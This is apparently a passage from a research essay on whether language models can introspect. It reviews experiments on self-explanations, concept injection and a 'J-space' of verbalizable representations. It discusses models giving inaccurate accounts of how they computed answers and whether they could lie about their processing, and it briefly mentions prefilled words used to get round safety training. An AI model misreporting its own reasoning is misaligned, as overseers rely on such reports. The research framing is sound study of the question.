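Some researchers make the stronger claim that models have no access to their own processing at all. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues give this as their first reason for doubting self-explanations. Drawing on earlier work by Sarkar, they argue that a self-explanation comes from the same process as any other prediction, and that this process has no information about how it made its earlier predictions. They conclude, slightly more cautiously, that genuine introspection is unlikely.

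The same process does produce both, but it doesn't follow that the process has no information to use. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own running list of numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer turns the current token's list into a query, which specifies what kind of information to look for. For every earlier token, the layer has already computed a key, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which is the information itself. The layer compares the query with the keys and adds a mixture of the values to the current list, giving the most weight to values whose keys match best. In the second step, the layer processes the current token's list on its own. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token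 Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that attention is the only path between one token's activations and another's.

The keys and values at each layer depend on what the layers below have computed. If r(i, k) is the list for token i after layer k, then

r(i, k) = h_k( r(1, k−1), r(2, k−1), …, r(i, k−1) )

where h_k is whatever layer k does. Take an imaginary model with 30 layers that settles on a last digit of 5 at layer 18, just before it writes "95". When it later writes "carried", it can read that result from layer 19 onwards, which leaves twelve layers in which to use it. No later token can read what layer 30 computed, except through its effect on the token that the model wrote. An essay on *information flow in transformers* describes the general trade-off, which is that the more processing a value needs, the later in a pass the model can read it.

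Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore probably still had access to "near 92" and "ends in 5" when it explained its answer, and the claim that models lack access is too strong. Models can also use information in the stored keys and values of earlier text. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept only there, and the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked about a planted concept rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

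Models may not use a stored intermediate result such as "near 92" when they explain a sum. Training shaped the queries and keys to fetch whatever improves predictions, and the digits in the question may be enough to predict a human-sounding explanation. Even if a model did fetch "near 92", it would still have to infer from this that it had estimated. To test whether the explanation depends on such results, researchers could wait until the model has written "95", erase "near 92" from the stored keys and values, and see whether the explanation changes.

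### People who misstate their reasons

People also give fluent reasons that turn out to be wrong. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row at a shop and asked 52 passers-by, in what looked like a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality and why.

People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the full figures from a later report by the same two researchers as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they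 thought they had misheard or were "dealing with a madman".

The study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. People may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. The researchers had set out to study the smell of garments and noticed the position effect by accident. In some of the later position studies that Nakajima and colleagues review, people preferred items on the right. In others they preferred the middle, and in one, shoppers preferred the right only when they were in a hurry.

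In a less famous experiment from the same paper, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would influence someone.

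For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' estimates correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects, and the observers did no better. Readers and observers gave very similar answers on all four. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what influences people. They proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer given a general description of the situation.

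This is close to what researchers now call privileged access, a language model's ability to learn something about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from the same text and behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching how they behave.

The parallel with Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for the source of the explanation, since a shopper's praise for the knit and the model's report of carrying could both have come from common ideas about what usually happens. It is weaker for what was being explained. Nisbett and Wilson asked what had influenced a choice, while Lindsey and colleagues asked for the steps of a calculation. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects to using the stocking study against introspection because the cause of a decision is not the process of deciding. People also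 seem more willing to admit ignorance about some of their processes. If you ask people how they recalled their mother's maiden name, they will usually say that it just came to them, whereas the model gave an explanation for something it had done in a single forward pass.

The shoppers may have believed what they said about the stockings. If so, they were honestly mistaken, and the study shows only that people can explain themselves fluently without access to the real cause, not that they have no belief about it. Anyone who uses the study to argue that models have nothing to misreport must also assume that models, unlike the shoppers, don't come to believe their explanations.

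### Do models know their own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter version of the observer test on language models. They used the probabilities that each model assigns to text, because these can be measured directly. A model that assigns a higher probability to "the cats are asleep" than to "the cats is asleep" has, in one sense, a preference for the first. Researchers can calculate that preference from the probabilities, and can also ask the model which sentence is better English.

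For sentences S1 and S2, the direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

The stated preference, ΔMeta, compares the probabilities the model gives to the answers "1" and "2" when it is prompted to choose between two sentences, averaged over both orders. If a model can access its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow another model's.

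Model A might predict itself better than it predicts model B only because the two learned different things. So Song and colleagues compared every pair among 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and took into account how similar the two models' direct preferences were. Some models had the same design and training but different random starting weights. If A's answers matched the probabilities of such a closely related model as well as they matched A's own, there would be no sign of privileged access.

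The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in grammar. The researchers started with 1,048 pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because questions that every model answers alike can't reveal self-knowledge. In the second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continued a passage, using a thousand items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no right answer, so a model couldn't match its own probabilities just by being right.

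The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. But their stated preferences correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. These preferences correlated about as strongly with the probabilities of similar models, and the correlation with a model's own probabilities did not differ significantly from the correlation with its twin's. After adjusting for similarity, models predicted themselves slightly less well than expected. The second experiment and an analysis limited to the largest models showed the same pattern.

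This is good evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether models know their own mechanisms. A model's probabilities come out of its last layer, which is not accessible from later tokens, and the model never needs to multiply them together to get the probability of a whole sentence. Intermediate results of an addition may sit in middle layers, which are easier to access from later tokens. So a model could fail this test and still have some access to how it added. The twins also came from only one model family, OLMo-2.

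Song and colleagues warn that theirs is a null result and that larger, closed models might do better. Lederman and Mahowald later write, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), that the work showed a failure in "some (smaller) models". *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also stresses that the conclusion rests on null results and treats the question as open.

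### Results from newer models

The main contrary evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

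(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they would behave. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, with differences ranging from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

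Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, which were given only the question and the answer. The other models' explanations therefore provided almost nine tenths of the benefit, and their share was even higher in the other model families. A sceptic would expect roughly this result if models mostly build their explanations from the visible text.

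The remaining advantage could have more than one source. Some models could draw on reasoning they had written out before answering, although Gemma 3 had no such reasoning and still did slightly better with its own explanations. The main comparison also used no near twins, which were central to Song and colleagues' design. A model might predict its own behaviour better because the same tendencies shape its explanation and its next answer, in which case it wouldn't need any information about how it reached the first answer.

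Comparisons like this can depend heavily on how similar the models are. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But an older Llama model scored 77.0, and a variant trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. If the researchers had compared Llama-3.1-8B only with Qwen3-8B, its higher score would have looked like knowledge that only Llama-3.1-8B could have.

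Other apparent successes have turned out not to require access to the model's internal states. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they caused in a model, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated this experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the model or better. In another version, they trained the probe that defined the groups on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always guessing the larger group.

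Something similar happened with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could tell its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later work found that models judge their own temperature no better than other models'. Very random text looks random to any reader, so a model could guess that its temperature was high from the text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys this research, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

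### No obvious reward

The sceptic's case rests largely on the lack of an obvious reason for training to produce self-representation. The main objection is that models often learn things for no reason anyone can see. Rofin and colleagues studied features that don't help predict the next token and found two ways training produces them. In pre-caching, a feature forms at one token because the model will use it at a later token. In circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others because the model uses the same weights at every position.

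They tested this on a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. The network represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less well than the others. Pressure to predict the next move had no clear influence on how it represented those squares, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed. A model might come to store how it did a sum in the same way, even if storing this doesn't help it do the sum.

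The sceptic can reply that these features helped the model make some prediction during training. In Rofin and colleagues' analysis, the whole training signal comes from predicting tokens, so anyone who thinks models represent their own methods should be able to suggest which predictions this would improve. To predict the words that follow a sum in human text, a model benefits most from storing what a person would have done, so it might represent carrying even if it doesn't carry when it adds.

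The reply is weaker for models that have also trained on their own output. Developers now reward models for reaching correct proofs and working code through long reasoning that the models write themselves. A model that knew it had only estimated a number might check it. The sceptical essay discusses this kind of training and argues that introspection would probably add little, because a model can reread its reasoning and spot a bad step as it would in a stranger's work. But a model that adds two numbers within a single forward pass leaves no written steps to reread.

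The essay's other point is harder to answer. Even if training did reward some self-knowledge, such as a sense of when an answer is uncertain, there is no reason to expect general self-knowledge to come with it.

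## The view that models sincerely believe a false account of themselves

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have believed that it carried the one. People wrote most of its training text, and they usually explain addition by describing carrying. A model could absorb this as a theory of how addition works, apply it to itself and report the result. Its account of how it added 36 and 59 would then be an honest error, like Ben's, rather than a lie, because it would hold no contrary belief.

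Proponents of this view accept the sceptic's point that models learn to explain addition by imitating people, but they argue that this doesn't settle whether models believe the explanation. Pupils also learn to explain addition by copying their teachers, and they usually end up believing what they say.

An honest error of this kind would not count as introspection under the definition in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. The report "I carried the one" is inaccurate if the traced circuit is the complete mechanism. Their definition doesn't require a direct view of one's own mind, so it is compatible with accounts on which people understand themselves by applying the same theory they use to understand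 others.

Models seem to apply general theories to themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes one of the temperature experiments, in which a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The model seems to have relied on the idea that wild text comes from a high temperature, which is reasonable but was wrong in many of these cases.

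### Three things a model might believe about carrying

"Addition is done by carrying" is a belief about arithmetic, "Systems like me add by carrying" is a belief about a kind of system, and "I carried just now" is a belief about a single event. Models can explain long addition and work through it column by column, which is plenty of evidence that they have something like the first belief. But it isn't evidence that they have the third, just as a maths teacher may believe that addition is done by carrying and still round the numbers when adding up a restaurant bill.

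To hold the second belief, a model would have to believe that it, too, carries digits in arithmetic. Models don't apply everything they have read about people to themselves. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models to respond to statements about inner life, such as "my emotions get out of control", once as themselves and once as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim such states endorsed the statements about distress at 0.19 as themselves and at 0.47 as a person. The researchers think post-training strengthens this difference. Developers have little reason to train a similar exception for arithmetic, so models may still apply the human theory of arithmetic to themselves.

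Even a model that believed it generally adds by carrying might have no belief about how it did a particular sum. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, then asked for those weights in a separate conversation. A model could answer accurately by retrieving a stored fact about its preferences, without monitoring any decision. The claim "I add by carrying" could be stored in the same way, though it would be false.

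A model could infer the third belief from the second. If it believes that it adds by carrying, and 6 and 9 make 15, it can conclude that it must have carried. This would be a real belief about the event, but based on a theory rather than a record of what happened. A model with only the first belief could also write that it carried, because people describe the method in the first person. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out what else the supposed belief affects.

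### Predicting its own mistakes

A model that falsely believes it carries should misjudge which sums it is likely to get wrong, and researchers can look for this.

Researchers already know a fair amount about where models go wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligns the numbers, as if one had been shifted a few places. In the second, which the researchers call a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

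Close carry errors look like independent accidents. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, and makes no other mistakes, its chance of getting a sum with n of them right is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, for example, ten close carries would leave the model about a 60% chance of a correct answer.

A pupil who sometimes forgets to carry would make different mistakes. The pupil could go wrong in any column that carries, whether it adds up to 10 or 16, but not in a column that adds up to 9. In 777,777 + 888,888, every column carries, and none is close to the borderline between 9 and 10. In 352,718 + 647,281, every column adds up to 9, so there is nothing to carry. A model that believes it carries should expect more trouble with the first sum, but the pattern that Bie and colleagues found suggests that the second has more places to go wrong. A real test would use longer numbers with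 less regular answers.

The order in which models write digits may explain part of this pattern. They write the answer from left to right, so they have to settle each digit before writing the next, whereas a pupil who works from the right already knows each carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that column carries only if the ones column does. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that when models add several numbers, they struggle in cases where looking one column ahead isn't enough to determine the carry.

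Bie and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict their own errors. A researcher could show a model pairs of sums and ask which one it is more likely to get wrong, then ask the same about a schoolchild. If the model predicts the same errors for itself as for the schoolchild, it may believe that it carries digits, or it may only be repeating what teachers say about carrying. The researcher could then tell the model that it combines an estimate with a memorised last digit. If the model sincerely believed that it carried and now accepts the correction, its predictions should change along with its explanation. If only the explanation changes, the model probably had little belief that it carried.

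The model should make its predictions before it does the sums and before it explains itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes on activations from three-digit sums, and the probes classified the model's answers as correct or incorrect with over 90% accuracy. A model that could use this information might spot its own mistakes without any belief about carrying. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study that inferred a model's earlier belief from its later answer to a simpler question. The later answer shows only what the model favours by then. Similarly, once "I carried the one" is in the transcript, the model can read it and make predictions to match.

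### Showing the working

The honest-error view assumes that the model was making a claim about itself. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of the mechanism. A model's explanation is a new output generated with the original answer as context, and Choi considers it correct if it fits the structure of the subject.

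By this standard, the model's reply about 36+59 is correct. If the reply only showed the steps of the calculation, as a mathematician does when writing "we now divide both sides by two", it was neither a lie nor an honest error.

Choi adds that people are in the same position, since nobody explains a remark by listing the neurons involved. But people can also describe the steps they took, which is a level between neurons and justifications. Someone who says "I rounded 59 up to 60 and took one off at the end" is giving such a description, and it can be false even though the arithmetic is right. "How did you get that?" is a more natural way to ask for this kind of description than "why is it 95?" *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving a plausible reason for a decision from identifying where the decision came from.

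Researchers could ask the two questions separately, first asking the model to show that 95 is correct, then asking which steps led it to write 95 and adding that it may not have used the school method. If the model described carrying in its first reply, but in its second gave a different answer or said it couldn't tell, its original reply was probably a justification. If it described carrying both times, this would be less likely. In the original conversation, the model received only the ambiguous question and a request to be brief, so its reply could still have been a justification.

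### A tool that does nothing

If a model believes something about itself, irrelevant changes in the conversation shouldn't easily alter what it says. Szeider (March 2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* by changing the description of a useless tool and recording whether models' ratings of their own strain changed. The study didn't reword any questions or ask models how they had computed an answer.

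Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and added a new requirement each time. With each action, the model described its state in a few words and rated its strain from 1 to 7. In half of the 80 main runs, it could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting it to a neutral state. In the other half, it had a tool for checking system status. Neither tool affected the task.

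On average, ratings fell by 1.17 points after a model used the relief tool. The table gives the change for each model.

| Model | After the relief tool | After the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they were already around 2. In further runs, Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply more neutral, and ratings fell about as much. He also told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat any talk of strain as cosmetic. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell, but Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

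The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have sought relief when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. The status tool is a check on this, but Claude used it only 10 times and Gemini 11 times. The models' verbal descriptions of their state also didn't change significantly.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The ratings may not reflect any internal state, or the tool may have worked like a placebo, changing a real state that the models then reported accurately. The honest-error view suggests a third possibility, that a model that can't observe its own state might reasonably believe the tool's message that its state had been reset. But Gemini's and Grok's ratings fell even after the models had been told that the tool's language meant nothing, which counts against this third interpretation.

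A similar experiment on addition could give the model a tool described as switching it to "estimation mode" but which does nothing. If the model reported that it had estimated, this would show that its account of its method is easy to change. That alone wouldn't show that it had no belief about its method, since people also revise their beliefs when misinformed.

Rewording the question would be a more direct test, but models are also inconsistent about facts and maths. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly older models on paraphrased questions. For some models and topics, up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets got conflicting answers. If a model says it carried digits when asked one way and estimated when asked another, this counts specifically against a belief about itself only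 if the model is much more consistent about other things it knows.

Plisiecki and colleagues found that some of models' self-descriptions were quite stable. Models' scores on the same trait correlated at 0.84 between questionnaires that shared no sentences, and at 0.93 over eight months. But the traits concerned inner life and character, such as warmth and distress. When the researchers rewrote some of the warmth statements in functional terms, beginning "I process", the new versions no longer measured the trait. These results therefore give little reason to expect models' descriptions of their mechanisms to be as stable.

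### Belief or verbal habit

A critic could say that a self-description is only a verbal habit if it changes with the framing and guides nothing else. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) offers a suggestive case. Six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then were told the correct matches and explained their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and began 108 of them by thanking the user. When given the answers without any background, it was also the least accurate model, at 23% (guessing would give 33%), and the most confident, at 88% on average.

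Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of what produced the judgement. The evidence fits the objection but doesn't establish it. There were only three texts, and each conversation was separate, so admitting to a stereotype in one could not have improved a guess in another. Lee suggests repeating the task in the same conversation after the explanation to test whether the admission changes anything.

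In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations did help predict what models would do on similar cases, providing 42.8% of the possible improvement for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so its first choice did not come from a principle it applied consistently.

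Those who think models are sincerely mistaken about themselves can reply that people's beliefs about themselves are unstable too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites research in which experimenters secretly changed the outcome of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for them. Few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs about why they choose things.

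This reply answers the point about instability well, but it is weaker against the objection that the description guides nothing else. A shopper who comes to believe that she chose her stockings for the knit may look for that knit next time, even if she is wrong about why she chose them. A sincere belief in "I carried the one" should have a similar effect, such as making the model less confident about 777,777 + 888,888 than about a sum with nothing to carry. The only evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku holds this belief is the sentence itself, which it could have written without believing it.

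## The view that models have partial knowledge of their own processing

A third view is that models register some facts about their own processing, such as which concepts are active or whether they are likely to know an answer, and can sometimes report them. A model could have this partial knowledge and still be wrong about how it adds. To test self-reports without assuming they are accurate, researchers change something inside the model, keep the input text the same, and check whether the model's description of itself changes to match.

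If this view is right, a model could in principle lie about some parts of its processing, because it would have true beliefs about them to contradict. It therefore matters which parts the model knows about, and whether they include the steps of a calculation.

### Planting a concept

The best-known experiments come from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, tested nine Claude models with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern of activations for "bread", he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

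v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever the model computes when someone asks it about anything at all, and what is left should stand for bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection.

The model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply.

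Just saying "bread" would show very little, as in the earlier example of a model pushed to say "love". A reply counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before or while naming it, because being pushed to say "bread" doesn't by itself make a model say "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best-performing injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought. Chance can't easily explain that success rate, given that there were no false alarms and the model also had to name the right word out of the whole language.

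Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. Injections might make a model say yes to everything, so he repeated them with 20 questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater and whether the model has a physical form. The models did not say yes more often. A model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the injected concept, so he tried a prompt that allowed a model that detected nothing to talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

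The model's replies often include details that the evidence doesn't support. After Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and added that it seemed overly intense. He could confirm the injection and that the model had roughly the right concept, but the intensity may be an embellishment. The model's ability to notice injections depends heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one.

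### Later replications

Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models, though with some complications. According to a summary by Singh and colleagues, Theia Vogel replicated the basic result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with suitable prompting. Rivera and Africa trained a similar model to detect injections, and it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. This shows that a model can learn to detect injections, but not that it could do so before training.

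Lederman and Mahowald found that models can often tell that something has happened without being able to tell what. When asked to name the injected concept, the models fall back on common words like "apple". Lindsey's data contained hints of this. When he injected random patterns with no particular meaning, at a much higher strength, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100, and the words it named followed no obvious pattern. A version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported injected thoughts when there were none, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

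Macar, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Google's Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. They found a set of components, spread across the network, that respond to anomalies. Adding a single learned pattern to the activations improved detection by about 75% on new concepts without changing most of the underlying computation. This suggests that a model may register more injections than it reports, and that post-training affects how readily it reports them. Opus 4.1's 20% detection rate could therefore understate how many injections it registers.

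In all of these experiments, though, researchers put a concept into the model, and the model reports only what is present. It does not report what it did with the concept or how the concept led to any answer.

### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models where an output came from. Users of a developer's interface can write part of a language model's reply, and the model then continues as though it had written those words. Lindsey gave models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

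Models usually said the word "bread" was an accident. They were right, but anyone reading the conversation could have worked this out, since bread has little to do with crooked paintings. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations on the sentence, before the word appeared, and left the text unchanged, the models were more likely to say that they had meant it. They also made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

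The effect depended on which concept he injected and when. He compared it against trials with no injection and trials with an unrelated concept, and counted only the reduction beyond the lower of the two. Injecting "bread" during the later question instead did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other models showed some.

Of the experiments on self-knowledge described so far, this one comes closest to finding a belief about how an output came about. The model was asked whether it had meant to write a word, and it answered differently in two conversations with identical text because its activations before the word differed. Lindsey wrote "bread" in both conversations, so the model was wrong when it said it had meant the word, and the planted concept caused the error. Whatever the models' answers were based on can therefore misrepresent how an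 output came about, which the lookup feature in the addition circuit can't do.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, compare the word that appeared with the word the model had been about to produce. On this account, the model says it meant the word if the two match and calls it an accident if they don't. Such a check would be useful because people often insert words into a model's responses to get round its safety training. This is a simpler description of what the models did, since checking whether two things match needn't involve any thought about intentions, and "I meant to say that" may only be how people usually describe a match.

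The models also may not have consulted a plan to say "bread". The injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a natural response to it. Models could still copy the sentence correctly, so they had not misread it, but Lindsey acknowledges that a model could draw on anything between the raw text and a fully formed prediction.

Even on the generous reading, the model's self-knowledge is limited to whether a word matches what it was going to say. Suppose a researcher typed 84 as the model's answer to 36+59, and the model rejected it but accepted 95 as its own. The model would have distinguished its own answer from someone else's, but it might still be unable to tell whether it had carried a one.

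### Familiar names

Models also keep track of what they know. In the study that described the addition circuit, Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. The model declines by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for familiar people and things, which suppress the features for declining, and the model answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin, which the researchers made up, doesn't activate the features for familiar names, so the model says it can't find such a person. When the researchers intervened to make the model treat Batkin as familiar, the model said he played chess.

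These features carry information about the model, which "the sum ends in 5" does not. Whether the model knows anything about Michael Jordan depends on its training, unlike the fact that he is a basketball player.

The features can also be wrong. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, even though it could not recall any of his papers.

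A model seems to judge whether it knows something without first testing whether it can retrieve it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* points out that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person, and treats this as an example of how a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without examining its activations. The model has, in effect, learned which kinds of name it tends to know about.

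Features that mark a name as familiar give a model a real but limited kind of self-knowledge. If a model said "I don't know who that is" about Michael Jordan while these features marked him as familiar, the statement could be a lie. This self-knowledge would not help with an account of how the model did something, because the features predict, before the model answers, whether an answer is available.

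### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic supervised by Lindsey tried to find out in general which internal information a model can talk about. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that people are unaware of. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it is available to many of these processes, and this is the information people can report and reason with.

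To look for something similar in Claude, the team developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. It starts from a question about cause and effect. If a researcher made a small change to the activations at some layer, how would that change what the model says, either now or later in the text? For each layer ℓ, the team computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h(final, t′) is the list after the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of numbers showing how much a slight change in each item of the first list changes each item of the second. E denotes the average of these tables over many positions in a thousand passages of text.

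The averaging is important. In any one passage, an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to that passage. These effects largely cancel out over a thousand passages, and what remains is a general tendency to make the model say certain words if the occasion arises. To read the activations at a given point, the team computed

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

W_U is the model's own table for converting final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by how ready the model is, in this sense, to output them.

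At any one point, only about 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active. "J-space" is the team's name for the part of the activations that can be built from a few of these patterns. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations and carries recognisable content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. In a more demanding test, they took full patterns for concepts, extracted as Lindsey had done, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the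 model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how models name injected thoughts. They wrote the start of the reply, in which the model claimed to detect a thought, so the model only had to name it. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question. When the team injected "lightning" at that earlier point, the model named lightning instead. So even a wrong guess may come from something that was active in the model, though this version of the test can't show whether a model notices an injection.

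### What suppression removes

Sonnet 4.5 uses the J-space for reasoning as well as for reports. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the question nor the answer, and when the team replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the answer matching the new word on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

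The team then suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a band of layers. They spared the words the model was about to output so that it could still produce text. Even the heaviest suppression barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a given passage. Scores on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and scores on analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation and sonnets dropped well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on maths word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text contained information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

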